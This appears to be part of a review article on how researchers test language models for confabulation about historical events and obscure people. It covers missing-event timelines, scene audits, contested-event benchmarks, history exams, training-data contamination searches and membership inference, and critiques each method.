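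The result without records is roughly what we should expect, because the format called for a personal anecdote and the model had almost nothing to build one from. The experiment shows that newer models will still supply a life story under those conditions, but it can't show how often they would do so if a user made it easy to abstain.

The 83.3 percent failure rate is harder to interpret because it combines entries that invented an anecdote with entries that properly left it out. A program chose the excerpts by searching Renze's records for up to six words from the day's quotation, so the search for a quotation about patience might have found nothing useful about her life. Raters also had to mark an entry as unverified if it made no checkable claim. If GPT-5.4 followed its instructions and left out the anecdote, it failed the test, just as an abstention counts as a miss under the basic instruction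 of the missing-event test.

The raters also saw only short excerpts from the records. They marked no entries as contradicted, not even any of the 60 originals, although the first audit had found contradictions in about one in twenty original entries. The rerun was evidently poor at catching outright falsehoods.

Renze's study covers one life, and she is its subject, its author and the final judge of disputed facts. She made only four such rulings, and models did the rest of the labelling. An AI system also drafted the paper under her direction. To protect her privacy, she published only the date and label of each entry, so outsiders can count the labels but can't check them against the scenes. She proposes a blind human check of a sample, which would be useful. Since she knows what happened to her, she could settle many scenes that her papers don't cover.

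### Why "unverified" does not mean "false"

Renze's headline figure is that 96.7 percent of entries failed verification. The record contradicts only 5.2 percent, and the other failures were scenes labelled weak or unverified. The share that is false could therefore be anywhere from 5.2 percent, if all those scenes happened, to 96.7 percent, if none did. Counting labels can't narrow that range, because even two memoirs leave out most of a person's life.

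In the audit, for example, the auditor flagged what three entries said about Renze's education as a recurring falsehood, but Renze then confirmed that it was true. This kind of correction isn't possible when the person described is dead.

The absence of a fact from a record is some evidence against it when the record would almost certainly have included it. A woman who publishes two memoirs would probably mention her children in them, but she might well leave out her working hours. Min and colleagues used this reasoning when they treated a film's absence from an actor's Wikipedia page as evidence that she had not appeared in it. The argument is weaker when the record is thinner, and it is very weak for a person known only from a handful of letters.

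The way the entries were written still gives good reason to think that most of Renze's unverified scenes are inventions, because the models had no account of those scenes to draw on. A detailed memory written without a source is a confabulation even if something like it once took place, as is a lucky hit in the missing-event test. Conversely, a model may repeat a true fact from a source that the checker has never seen. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know what the model had read as well as what the record contains.

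### Contested events

The errors described so far have been things that a model added, but *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) also examines what models leave out. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. Each event has a factual summary and a revisionist one, which distorts the event as a government or political movement has done. Models wrote about every event in 11 formats, including a museum label, a textbook passage, a social media post and a fact check. Three judge models then decided by majority whether each text was closer to the factual summary.

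With neutral requests, the share of texts that failed this test ranged from 10.6 percent for Grok-3-mini to 31.6 percent for Mistral-7B. Social media posts and museum labels had some of the highest failure rates, and fact checks and textbook passages had some of the lowest. When the request openly asked for the revisionist version, between 80.7 and 96.9 percent of the texts failed. All five models were small or mid-sized, so these rates probably don't describe the leading models of late 2026.

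Models rarely endorsed the revisionist account in full, which made up between 0.8 and 4.2 percent of the failures, depending on the model. More often they softened the event or left out its worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". This accounted for 54.5 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's failures. Grok-3-mini more often presented the two accounts as equally valid. A check of atomic facts would miss much of this, because every statement in a sanitised text can be true.

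The method is less suited to cases where a model invents an event. One request was for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, meaning the explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym. A model instead described a dam that burst on 24 August and killed hundreds of people. This is a confabulation, but it is unrelated to the Soviet version of events, in which Kyshtym was only a small accident. The scoring scale runs from a revisionist account to a factual one and has no place for a different, invented disaster. The request was also vague because it never named Kyshtym.

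No professional historians helped write the summaries or judge the texts. Seven countries account for 84 percent of the events, and Iran's failure rate, the highest of any country, is based on a single event. The judge models agreed with the majority of five human raters on 86 percent of a sample of only 30 texts.

### Questions from the period itself

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, took their ground truth from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. They avoided famous authors, and when they blanked out obscure names in some of the books, four models restored none of them in 240 attempts. They wrote 866 questions from the texts, which the model must answer as someone in a particular setting would have. For example, it might have to give the view of an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 or the contents of an American encyclopedia in 1897.

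Sixty-two of the questions test abstention. One asks what a 1924 radio textbook gives as the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. These antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the correct reply is "insufficient information". A model that accurately lists their advantages still gets the question wrong.

Underwood and colleagues report a single score for the 234 questions on abstention, knowledge and inference, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 percent. Even if every point it lost was on abstention questions, it must have answered about 85 percent of those correctly. That looks far better than earlier models' record on SimpleQA, where most seldom declined to answer. But Chronologic's instructions are to abstain when the period could not have supplied an answer. General knowledge is enough to spot a device too modern for 1924, which is a different problem from recognising that one knows nothing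 about a particular village teacher.

Another 359 questions require the model to restore a hidden part of a text, much like the missing-event test. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 percent on these. The remaining 273 require a short piece of writing, such as a line of dialogue for a character in a novel, and no model scored above 71.7 percent on them.

Since many answers could suit such a request, Underwood and colleagues grade most answers by comparison. For each question, a judge model compares genuine period passages and weaker alternatives in pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, uses the results to assign each text a strength, such that a text of strength a beats one of strength b with probability eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ). The judge then compares the new answer with the same texts to place it on a scale where a typical genuine passage scores 0.90.

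One of these questions asks how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have answered the suggestion that rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o defended the smooth-bores "until rifled technology matures further" and scored 0.16, probably because the phrase implies an outcome the engineer could not have known. Such answers are hard for people to judge too, and two readers shown the same pair preferred the same one only two thirds of the time. The automatic ranking agreed with people about as often.

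A high score on this part of Chronologic means that an answer fits its period, whether or not the person in question ever said it. A made-up opinion attributed to a Quaker editor of the 1860s can earn full marks if it sounds right, so the test rewards the same skill that makes a confabulated life story convincing.

### History exams

Exams come with ready-made questions and marking schemes, and some also allow a comparison with people. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) was the earliest large test of this kind for world history. It drew its questions from a databank covering 600 past societies. A model had to choose whether a feature, such as writing, was present, absent, inferred to be present or inferred to be absent. The best of seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 46 percent, compared with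 25 percent for guessing. The options usefully separate direct evidence from inference, but a model that only picks from four options cannot make up an event.

Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exam in history, the Matura, from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 96.6 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.2. Human candidates averaged 44.1. Most models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by as much as 10.8 percentage points. They also had trouble with chronology. On one question, four of the eight failed every attempt to identify the oldest of three documents, although they recognised the documents. The exam papers and official answers are online, so the models may have met some of them in training.

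The essay marks deserve particular caution. Some topics required models to argue against the stated thesis, but they often agreed with it instead. GPT-5.4 did so in two thirds of these essays. Essays on the wrong side still averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for essays on the right side. Because the marks barely depend on which side an essay argues, they reward fluent writing, and confabulated text is also very fluent.

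*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results from a test of knowledge about the Chinese imperial examination, which selected officials for some 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions and 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. One question asks how inspections at the entrance prevented cheating under the Qing dynasty. Each answer earns points for the criteria it meets and loses points for errors and other faults, and its score is the total divided by the points available. Qwen3-235B scored highest of 18 models on the three tasks that cover terms, facts and reasoning, with 28.1 out of 100.

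The models' totals were low mainly because their answers left points out. Gemini 3 Pro met only 26 percent of the criteria for organising facts, but its highest rate for any type of penalty was 5 percent, so the low totals don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. Kimi K2's score rose to 36.1 when the researchers gave it a more professional prompt. On terms and facts, the leading models remained far behind historians who could consult books.

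Gao and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge because its scores agreed most closely with historians' scores in a trial (correlation 0.77). A version of DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the models tested, and it ranked second, so the judge may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

Scores of 97 on one exam and 28 on another reflect how much detail each marking scheme requires, and neither measures how often the model invents facts. To find that rate, a researcher would have to go back to the answers and count false statements, omissions and abstentions separately.

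### Choosing a test

The choice between checking statements directly and using a missing-event test depends largely on how much documentation exists. Renze needed two memoirs and hundreds of thousands of words to find 19 contradictions. A missing-event test needs only a handful of dated events, which is often all that survives of an obscure life. However, it checks only one event at a time.

| Test | Request to the model | What counts as true | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
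|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing event | Supply one hidden event | The event in the documents | Guesses unlike the recorded event | False details within a hit |
| Atomic facts | Write a biography | An encyclopedia or chosen websites | Statements the source contradicts | Omissions, and inventions the source doesn't cover |
| Scene audit | Write a scene from a life | That person's records | Scenes that conflict with the records | Inventions on which the records are silent |
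| Paired accounts | Describe a contested event | A factual summary, set against a revisionist one | Denial, softening and false balance | Inventions that favour neither account |
| Period questions | Answer as a writer of the time | Passages from period texts | Anachronism and views that don't fit the setting | Plausible statements that nobody made |
| Exams | Answer set questions | A marking scheme | Wrong or missing facts that the scheme lists | Inventions outside the scheme |

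## Choosing people the model has not read about

A missing-event test measures guessing only if the model hasn't memorized the answer. If a researcher hides the 1845 entry in a timeline of Frederick Douglass, a model can fill in the publication of his first autobiography because many texts in its training data describe his life. The presence of test material in a model's training data is called contamination.

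Contamination affects the misses too, because the model may recall a real event that the timeline leaves out. A researcher therefore needs people who appear in an archive but hardly at all in the training data.

### The collection

Sui and colleagues looked for such people in the University of Chicago's *Black Writing and Thought Collection*, a digital archive the university built with the publisher Alexander Street Press. Its texts date from the early 1700s to modern times and include plays, fiction, folktales, interviews, speeches, pamphlets and letters. The version they used had 20,686 documents and 61.1 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

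The study's abstract overstates the case by calling these texts unpublished. Its later description shows that much of the material had already appeared in print, some of it by prominent writers. A sizable part, including interviews and trial transcripts, had been hard to obtain. A document's presence in the collection therefore doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't read it.

To check, the researchers needed a model whose training data they could search. They chose OLMo-2, a family of four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of OLMo-2's pretraining text as web pages, code, academic papers, mathematical writing, Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The list has no separate library of scanned books, so an old pamphlet would most likely have reached OLMo-2 through a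 web page.

### Searching for every sentence

Sui and colleagues split each document into sentences and searched all of OLMo-2's public training data for each sentence. They used Boyer–Moore matching, a 1977 method that can find an exact copy without examining every character.

Suppose a program is looking for "Vann" in "Teale paid Vann". It lines the name up with the first four characters, "Teal", and compares the last letters. "Vann" doesn't contain an l, so the program moves the name four places. The last letter is now compared with the a of "paid". "Vann" does contain an a, so the program moves the name two places to line up the two a's. The name is now level with "paid", and "Vann" doesn't contain a d, so the program moves it another four places. This time the last letters match but the ones before them don't. The program moves the name one place, and all four letters match. It has examined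 only 7 of the 15 characters.

For each document, the researchers added up the matches for all its sentences, so a sentence that appeared in 40 training documents added 40 to the total. They labelled documents with totals of 100 or more "seen" and dropped them, which removed 4,499 documents and left 16,187. They also excluded documents in other languages, and folktales and stories because these are fiction.

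A fixed limit of 100 does not adjust for document length. The dropped documents make up 22 percent of the collection but contain about half of its text, 30.2 million tokens. They average about 6,700 tokens, compared with 1,900 for those that remained. Longer works may be more likely to have reached the web, but a long document also has more sentences that can match by chance. The published procedure sets no minimum sentence length, so a common sentence such as "Thank you." could disqualify an interview the model had never read.

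Sui and colleagues accept that they probably dropped some documents unnecessarily, because they wanted above all to avoid keeping any that the model had read. But their rule can still keep such a document. At roughly 25 tokens a sentence, an average surviving document has about 76 sentences. If the training data contained one complete copy of it and no other trace, the total would be 76 and the document would pass as "unseen".

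A proportion would work better than a count. To build a set of texts that OLMo 2 had not read, Shi and colleagues took every run of 13 consecutive tokens in a text and calculated the share that appeared anywhere in the training data. They accepted a text only if the share was below 20 percent. By this measure, a complete copy scores 100 percent whether it has 10 sentences or 1,000, and "Thank you." is too short to count as a match.

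### Checking the labels against the model's behaviour

If the labels are right, OLMo-2 should be better at continuing the "seen" documents. Sui and colleagues tested this on 500 documents with each label. They gave the model the first 20 sentences of a document and had it write the next 25 in five passages, each continuing from what the model had already written. They scored each passage from 0 to 1 based on the words it shared with the real one, giving more weight to distinctive words.

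The average similarity was 0.3009 for "seen" documents and 0.2782 for "unseen" ones. The difference is statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 0.0115 to 0.0341) and was largest just after the real text ended, but it is small. Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.25. In a random pair with one document of each kind, the "seen" document would score higher 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

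The labels carry some information on average, but they can't establish whether any single document was in the training data. Many of them could be wrong. If half of the "unseen" documents were really in the training data, and training on a document raised its similarity by 0.045, the two groups would still differ by about 0.023, which is what the researchers found.

The gap might also have little to do with memory. The search was more likely to drop documents with stock sentences, which a model can predict without having read those documents. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, shows how much the choice of comparison texts matters. He used a public index to count how often sentences appeared in OLMo-2's main pretraining data, then tested whether a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model predicted famous lines more easily than sentences it had not read. He measured this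 with AUC, the chance that a text from the training data outscores one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the same famous lines in both tests, the AUC was 0.83 when the comparison sentences were those lines with a word or two changed, and 0.94 when they were ordinary modern prose.

### Counting names

An "unseen" document can still mention someone the model has read about elsewhere. Sui and colleagues therefore extracted up to 10,000 of the most frequent personal names from the remaining documents and kept only those that appeared no more than 50 times, because more frequent names almost always belonged to well-known people with Wikipedia pages. They also required each name to appear in at least three documents, so that there would be enough material for a timeline.

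Aho–Corasick matching, a method from 1975, searches trillions of tokens for all the names in one pass, because searching separately for each name would be slow. It first merges the names into a tree, in which names with the same opening letters share a branch, and works out where to continue when a match breaks off.

Suppose the names are "vann" and "anna", and the text is "savannah". The program follows the letters v, a, n, n and reports "vann". The next letter, a, doesn't extend that name, but the last three letters of "vann" are also the start of "anna". The program switches to that branch, adds the a and reports "anna" without rereading any letters.

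Sui and colleagues saved the text around the matches for low-frequency names and checked a sample for false matches such as "Savannah". False matches and other people with the same name both raise a name's count, so they can only exclude somebody who should have qualified. The method therefore probably favours people with unusual names. Abbreviations and misspellings are a more serious problem because they lower the count, which could admit somebody who should have been excluded. An article about "Miss H. Vann", for example, would add nothing to the count for "Hester Vann".

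The researchers excluded names with 100 or more matches, which left 322. They then removed duplicates and people the documents mentioned only in passing.

| Step | Rule for staying in | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Any document in the collection | 20,686 documents |
| Sentence search | Fewer than 100 matches in the training data | 16,187 documents |
| Name search | Fewer than 100 matches in the training data | 322 names |
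| Manual filtering | More than a passing mention, and not a duplicate | 156 people |

### What 99 mentions could teach a model

A person whose name appears 99 times in the training data still passes. That seems lax, and *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) gives some grounds for concern. The researchers planted made-up biographies in the training data of their own models, repeating each one up to 256 times, and then tried to tell them from biographies they had left out, using only how well the model predicted the text. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the AUC was 0.54 for biographies that appeared once, 0.65 for four copies, 0.90 for 16 and 1.0 for 64.

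They also asked models to supply missing details. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was almost always right about biographies it had read 16 times, provided the question included most of the other facts. It did much worse when given only the name. A timeline with one missing event also supplies other facts about the person, so a model might fill the gap even if it gave nothing useful when asked about the name alone. A researcher therefore can't conclude from the name-only question that the model has no memory of the person's life.

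But 99 mentions of a name give a model less to memorise than 99 copies of a biography would, because some may be entries in lists or refer to other people. Wei and colleagues also found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training data. In 4 trillion tokens, 99 copies amount to about 2.5 per 100 billion, far fewer than the 16 that gave nearly perfect recall. Larger models need fewer copies, though, so the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 is the most likely to have retained something.

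Nik Khah's measurements on OLMo-2 are partly reassuring. Ordinary sentences from six novels were no easier to identify as training text when they appeared hundreds of times than when they appeared fewer than ten times. A strong signal emerged only above about 1,000 copies. He also compared how well OLMo-2 and another open model family predicted the same sentences. The model trained on more copies of a sentence tended to predict it better, but the correlation was only about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. He tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and he measured how predictable the wording was, not whether a model could answer a question about the content.

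The cut-off is therefore probably enough to guard against word-for-word memory in the smaller models, but it is less certain to guard against memory of facts. Reading the matching passages would check this directly. There are at most 15,444 of them, since each of the 156 people has at most 99 matches. A few assistants could sort them into namesakes, bare mentions and descriptions of a life, and remove anyone whose masked event appeared in them.

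### What an exact search misses

An exact search gives a minimum count of copies. Nik Khah notes that a curly quotation mark or a different line break can hide a copy, and that searching for a 140-word paragraph typically returns no matches even for novels that are certainly in the data. Searching by sentence, as Sui and colleagues did, avoids many of these misses. But old documents are often put on the web using scanning software that misreads letters. If "modern" became "modem" in one copy of a sermon, a search for the correct sentence would miss that copy.

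A model can also reproduce a passage after its developers have removed every exact copy from the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted the exact copies and trained new models on the remaining data. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the passages. Some of these had near-copies in the remaining data, while others followed a pattern the model could continue, such as counting. A stricter filter that also removed partial copies cut the figure to about 1 percent.

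Reworded copies of an archive document are harder to find than exact ones, because a search for the document's sentences would miss them. Models can still learn from such copies. In a variant of the Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues worded each copy of a biography differently, and the models still learned the facts. At high copy counts, the larger model was better at answering from the name alone when it had been trained on reworded copies than on identical ones.

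In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found many reworded versions of programming problems in the training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of them. The problem is probably much smaller for historical tests, because programming exercises circulate in far more versions than the life story of a forgotten teacher. Where it does occur, the source could be a local history page that retells the masked event in new words.

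To find such versions, the researchers turned texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, looked for close matches, and had a second model judge them. Processing about 260 gigabytes of text took two days on eight high-end processors. That text included only 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data, plus all the data from later training. A missing-event test would need much less computation if it looked for retellings only in documents that mention the person's name.

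### Models with private training data

These searches are impossible for models such as GPT-5, whose developers don't publish the training data. Sui and colleagues also tested many such models and found that they did not score significantly higher than comparable OLMo-2 models. But only OLMo-2 is audited, meaning that somebody has searched its training data for the test material.

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular text was in its training set, without access to the training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, on the theory that familiar text is easier to predict. But clichés and well-written sentences are easy to predict too. When Nik Khah replaced one word in sentences from novels with a near-synonym, models preferred the original more than 90 percent of the time. The preference was about as strong for sentences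 that appeared once in their training data as for those that appeared a hundred times, so it mostly reflected the novelist's better choice of word.

Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 after matching the texts inside and outside the training data for vocabulary, length and, where possible, date and quality. The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of these divides the model's prediction error by the text's compressed size, to allow for repetitive writing. It averaged only 0.59 on pretraining text, where an archive document would normally appear. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups of texts, scores for some methods moved by up to 0.42. An archive test is prone to that kind of mismatch because its documents differ from most web pages in age, style and subject.

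*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that stronger methods can succeed on pretrained models. These methods require training several additional models for comparison, which few historians could afford.

Most of these methods also need the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which many commercial services withhold. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses only the text a model writes. The model is given the first half of a passage at least 50 times, and its continuations are checked for how much of the real second half they reproduce. This method is similar to the behavioural check on OLMo-2, but it uses many attempts instead of one.

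Their method scored 0.83 for GPT-4o when it compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after March 2024. The score fell to 0.55 when they compared old and new versions of the same articles. The second test is hard for any method because the two versions share much of their text. Still, a researcher who saw only the first result might think the method was detecting only memory, when it was partly detecting a change of subject.

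A better approach for closed models is to start from documents that nobody had digitised when the model's training data was collected. If an archivist scans a box of letters after that date and keeps the scans offline, the model can't have read them. It may still have read about the same events in a newspaper, so the researcher should also search the web for the people's names and turn off the model's own web search. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) offers internet-scale exact text search, which would help with checking the names. Finding no results would be encouraging but not conclusive, because developers may also train on material that isn't on the public web.

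For open models, newer tools can check individual answers against the training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds the parts of an OLMo model's response that appear word for word in its training data and shows the source documents. It covers every stage of training for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2. If it traced an answer about Hester Vann's evening class to an article about the class, the hit would be a memory rather than a guess. SimpleTrace, from *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), focuses on the rarest matching phrases so that common expressions don't bury the useful results. It also tolerates some differences in spacing and character encoding. Neither tool can rule out that the model learned of an event in one wording and reported it in another.

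Publishing the test can expose later models to people that earlier models had not read about. Sui and colleagues plan to release their timelines if the collection's owners agree, and models trained after that may have read the answers, even if developers try to filter them out. Olmo 3's developers filtered its training data for test questions, yet Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data still contained at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a published logic test, word for word. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

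## Building the timeline from archive documents

After choosing their 156 people, Sui and colleagues needed reference answers for scoring. Archive documents rarely describe a person's life in order. A trial transcript may mention someone twice in 40 pages, and an interview may place the same person in Chicago at some point "after the war". The researchers used another language model to turn this material into a list of dated sentences.

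### One prompt for each person

For each person, Sui and colleagues gathered every remaining document that mentioned the name and put them into a single prompt for o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. They marked where each document began and ended and gave each a header with its title, author, collection, and place and year of publication. They instructed o3 to use only these documents, without prior knowledge or outside sources, and to return a table with one event per row.

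An event could be anything the documents attributed to the person, whether they acted, took part, watched, or were acted upon. The researchers included an event in the table if omitting it would make the person's activities, relationships, whereabouts or views noticeably harder to understand. Every group of mentions had to yield at least one event unless it was trivial or repeated another. The researchers set no target for the number of events, so a timeline could grow with the material.

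The table below shows what o3 might return for the evening class of Hester Vann, the invented teacher. The quoted letter is also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 1878-05 |
| Date precision | Month |
| Place | Marlow Ferry |
| Summary, in one sentence of at most 30 words | Vann opens an evening reading class for laundry workers in a church basement. |
| Event type | Agentive |
| Evidence, in at most 50 quoted words | "Miss Vann began her evening readers in the church basement this month, and nine laundresses came." |
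| Source | D1 (a letter from Amos Teale, 20 May 1878) |
| Confidence | High |
| Notes | None |

The masked-event test uses the date, the summary and sometimes the event type. The other fields are for checking the entry. With the quotation beside the summary, a reader can see that the letter supports the details about the basement and the laundry workers, without reading the rest of Teale's correspondence.

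### The five event types

Each event gets exactly one type. The definitions below follow the extraction prompt, and the examples are invented.

| Event type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agentive | Things the person does, including travel, attendance and publication | Vann publishes a spelling book. |
| Relational | Associations and dealings with other people or groups | Vann works with a local pastor to find books for her pupils. |
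| Observational | Things the person sees or records without being the main actor | Vann watches the river flood the lower town. |
| Cognitive | Beliefs, intentions, stated opinions and changes of mind | Vann argues that the county should pay for adult schooling. |
| Role | Jobs, titles, appointments and credits on projects or films | Vann becomes superintendent of schools. |

The event types overlap. If Vann wrote a newspaper report on the flood, the event would be agentive as a publication and observational as an eyewitness record. Working with the pastor is both something she does and a relationship. The instruction for such cases is to pick the most specific type, but the prompt doesn't rank the types by specificity, so two careful readers could choose differently. This matters when researchers compare scores by event type or give the type to a model as a hint.

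### Duplicates, namesakes, dates and conflicts

When two documents describe the same event without significant differences, o3 has to merge the two accounts into one row. Otherwise, one copy of the event can stay visible while the other is hidden, which gives away the answer.

When people share a name, o3 is instructed to include only events that belong to the right person. If o3 can't identify whose event it is, it can include the event with low confidence and a note about the doubt. Sui and colleagues used notes on conflicting documents to guide spot checks, but they don't describe removing low-confidence events. If another H. Vann paid a fine for selling liquor, that fine could become a clue in the teacher's timeline or the masked event.

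Dates take the form year-month-day, as far as the documents allow, with a precision label of day, month, year, decade or unknown. An undated event goes where the context suggests, or at the end if the context doesn't help, so the last entry in a timeline isn't always the latest event.

Relative dates are a likely source of error. A reader can work out which year "last spring" refers to in a letter only by knowing when the letter was written, but the header gives the year of publication, which for a reprinted letter could be a century later. *Time as Structure* (2026) reports an extreme case from legal documents. A date-reading program that used one fixed reference date for every document assigned a 2020 date to an expression in a text from 1984.

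The rule for conflicting documents is the most questionable. In the paper's main text, the rule is to prefer the statement with the strongest supporting evidence, but in the prompt it is to prefer the "most explicit statement". Suppose a church pamphlet of 1902 gives the opening of Vann's class as 3 March 1879, while Teale's letter, written within weeks of the opening, gives only the month. A historian would normally trust the letter. Under the prompt's rule, o3 should choose the pamphlet because an exact day is more explicit. It should also lower its confidence and note the conflict, but models taking the test would see the wrong date without any warning.

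### What three experts found

Three specialists in African American studies independently reviewed the timelines of 30 people. They judged 98.3 percent of the event summaries and 93.3 percent of the event types to be correct. That is a good result for the summaries, but if errors fall at random, about one in ten timelines with six events still contains at least one incorrect summary.

The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.791. The formula is:

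α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa. The experts' disagreement was about a fifth of what chance would predict, which puts alpha just short of 0.8, the usual standard for firm conclusions. Sui and colleagues give a single overall figure, so it's unclear whether the experts differed more over the facts or over the types.

The experts also found that only 20 of the 30 timelines (66.7 percent) included the person's most significant events. With so few timelines, the true share could plausibly be from 49 to 81 percent. The 98.3 percent figure measures precision, so it can't establish recall. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) notes the same limit for facts that models extract from company reports.

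Missing events deprive models of clues, and they make it more likely that a true guess will count as a miss.

There are three possible reasons for the omissions. The model may have overlooked the events, the collection may never have mentioned them, or the documents that mentioned them may have failed the contamination search. That search removed about half of the collection's text, and o3 received only what was left. Sui and colleagues don't report how often each happened. They could still use the removed documents to judge misses, even though it would be unsafe to mask an event that comes from them.

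A timeline that covers its documents well may still contain little about a person's life. The median timeline has six events, so a model typically gets five sentences when one is masked, or one for every 14 years of a 70-year life.

### Two automatic probes

The researchers also ran two automatic checks on the timelines with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They varied how much text they hid and measured how closely the model's answers resembled the original events.

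One probe reveals the masked event in steps. The model first sees none of the sentence, then its first word or part of a word, then a little more each time until only the last piece is missing. For Vann's class, one step would show "Vann opens an evening reading class" and hide the rest. As expected, similarity rose strongly as the hidden part shrank, with only minor dips. Sui and colleagues take this as a sign that most events have real content and are not stock phrases.

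The other probe hides two or three consecutive events, and the model must reconstruct all of them in order. The probe compares each answer with the corresponding event and averages the similarity scores. If the 1878 class and the 1879 church meeting are both hidden from Vann's timeline, the model loses its best clue to each, which is the other event. Average similarity fell as the number of hidden events rose from one to two to three, and it fell most for events that depend on their context.

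This second result is useful because the missing-event test depends on neighbouring events carrying information about each other. But some of the effect may come from shared names and wording, which can help a model without giving it any information about the life, since neighbouring events often come from the same document and o3 wrote all the summaries.

Neither probe can detect a false event. If o3 had made up the sentence "Vann opens a bakery for railway workers beside the station", revealing its first half would still help a model guess the rest. The plot of a novel would probably pass both probes easily. The probes also can't detect omissions, since they use only the events on the list. The main text presents them as support for the timelines as "reliable ground truth", while the appendix describes them as a sanity check, which is more accurate. Almost all the evidence that the timelines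 are accurate comes from the 30 that people read.

### When the document is wrong

Even a perfect summary of a document repeats the document's mistakes. The University of Chicago describes the corpus as a compilation of several collections, and Alexander Street's *Black Thought and Culture* is probably one of them. Stony Brook University Libraries' *black thought and culture trial through sept 30th* (2006) lists some of that collection's contents: the transcript of a Muhammad Ali trial, a full run of *The Black Panther* newspaper, 2,500 pages of oral histories from party members, and thousands of pages from a journal that published interviews with artists.

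These sources are valuable, but a historian would read each of them differently. Trial witnesses may contradict each other under oath, a party newspaper reports events to win support, and people giving interviews may misremember what they did 30 years earlier. The extraction rules treat all these sources alike and don't require a summary to name who made a claim, so one witness's accusation can become a plain statement of fact. If the accusation is false, the test would count a model's answer as a hit for matching it and as a miss for matching what really happened.

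Plans are a similar problem. A newspaper might announce that Vann will open a second school in September that never opens. *TimelineAgent* (Min, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for building timelines from news articles, with a separate stage that checks whether the text presents an event as denied, doubtful or conditional. It would leave out a school that Vann "would have opened if the board had paid". But when the timeline is about a person, the system treats events announced with "will" as factual, so the second school would still be included. Sui and colleagues' prompt has no specific rule for plans or conditions beyond its general requirement of explicit support.

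The corpus also contains fiction. Sui and colleagues removed 4,753 documents with the genre labels "Folktale" or "Story", and they mention no other genre. Plays therefore seem to have stayed in, unless the catalogue labels them as stories. There could be many, because the Textual Optics Lab's *Black Drama Collection*, from the same partnership between the university and Alexander Street, has about 1,200 plays by 200 playwrights. Short fiction under other labels might also remain, since Alexander Street's *Black Short Fiction and Folklore* includes fables, parables, ballads and novellas.

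Invented characters are nonetheless unlikely to make up much of the 156. A leading character's name appears before every speech in a printed play, so it would usually exceed the limit of 50 appearances in the collection. A minor character would seldom appear in three separate documents. A play about a real person is a greater risk, because its imagined scenes could enter that person's timeline alongside events from letters and interviews. o3 was given the document's title and author, but the prompt contains no instruction about fiction. Anyone with access to the timelines could quickly check for this problem by listing the genre of every document they cite.

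### How well models extract events and dates

Recent studies suggest that o3's high accuracy on individual events is believable. In *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues compared models with trained research assistants. Both worked from the same online encyclopedia profiles of 197 Chinese officials, whose careers came to more than 4,000 entries. The two best models found 9 to 10 percentage points more of the true career events than the assistants did. Grok-4.1-Fast, the strongest model, beat the assistants by 7.7 points on F1, which combines precision and recall.

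Those profiles are tidier than most archives. Zhu and colleagues built the ground truth by pooling the claims made by the assistants and the models, then having models check them against the sources. People and a separate search service audited the checks. But any event that the assistants and the models all missed never entered the pool, so the reported recall is probably too high for both groups.

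In another experiment, models extracted biographies better from about 30,000 tokens of selected excerpts than from whole web documents, typically about 300,000 tokens. Compared with a Wikipedia page, the excerpts raised F1 by 8.5 points and the whole documents raised it by 3.7. Sui and colleagues gave o3 whole documents, but these averaged only 1,900 tokens after the contamination search, so most of their prompts were probably far shorter than 300,000 tokens. Input length may explain some of the missing events, but probably not most.

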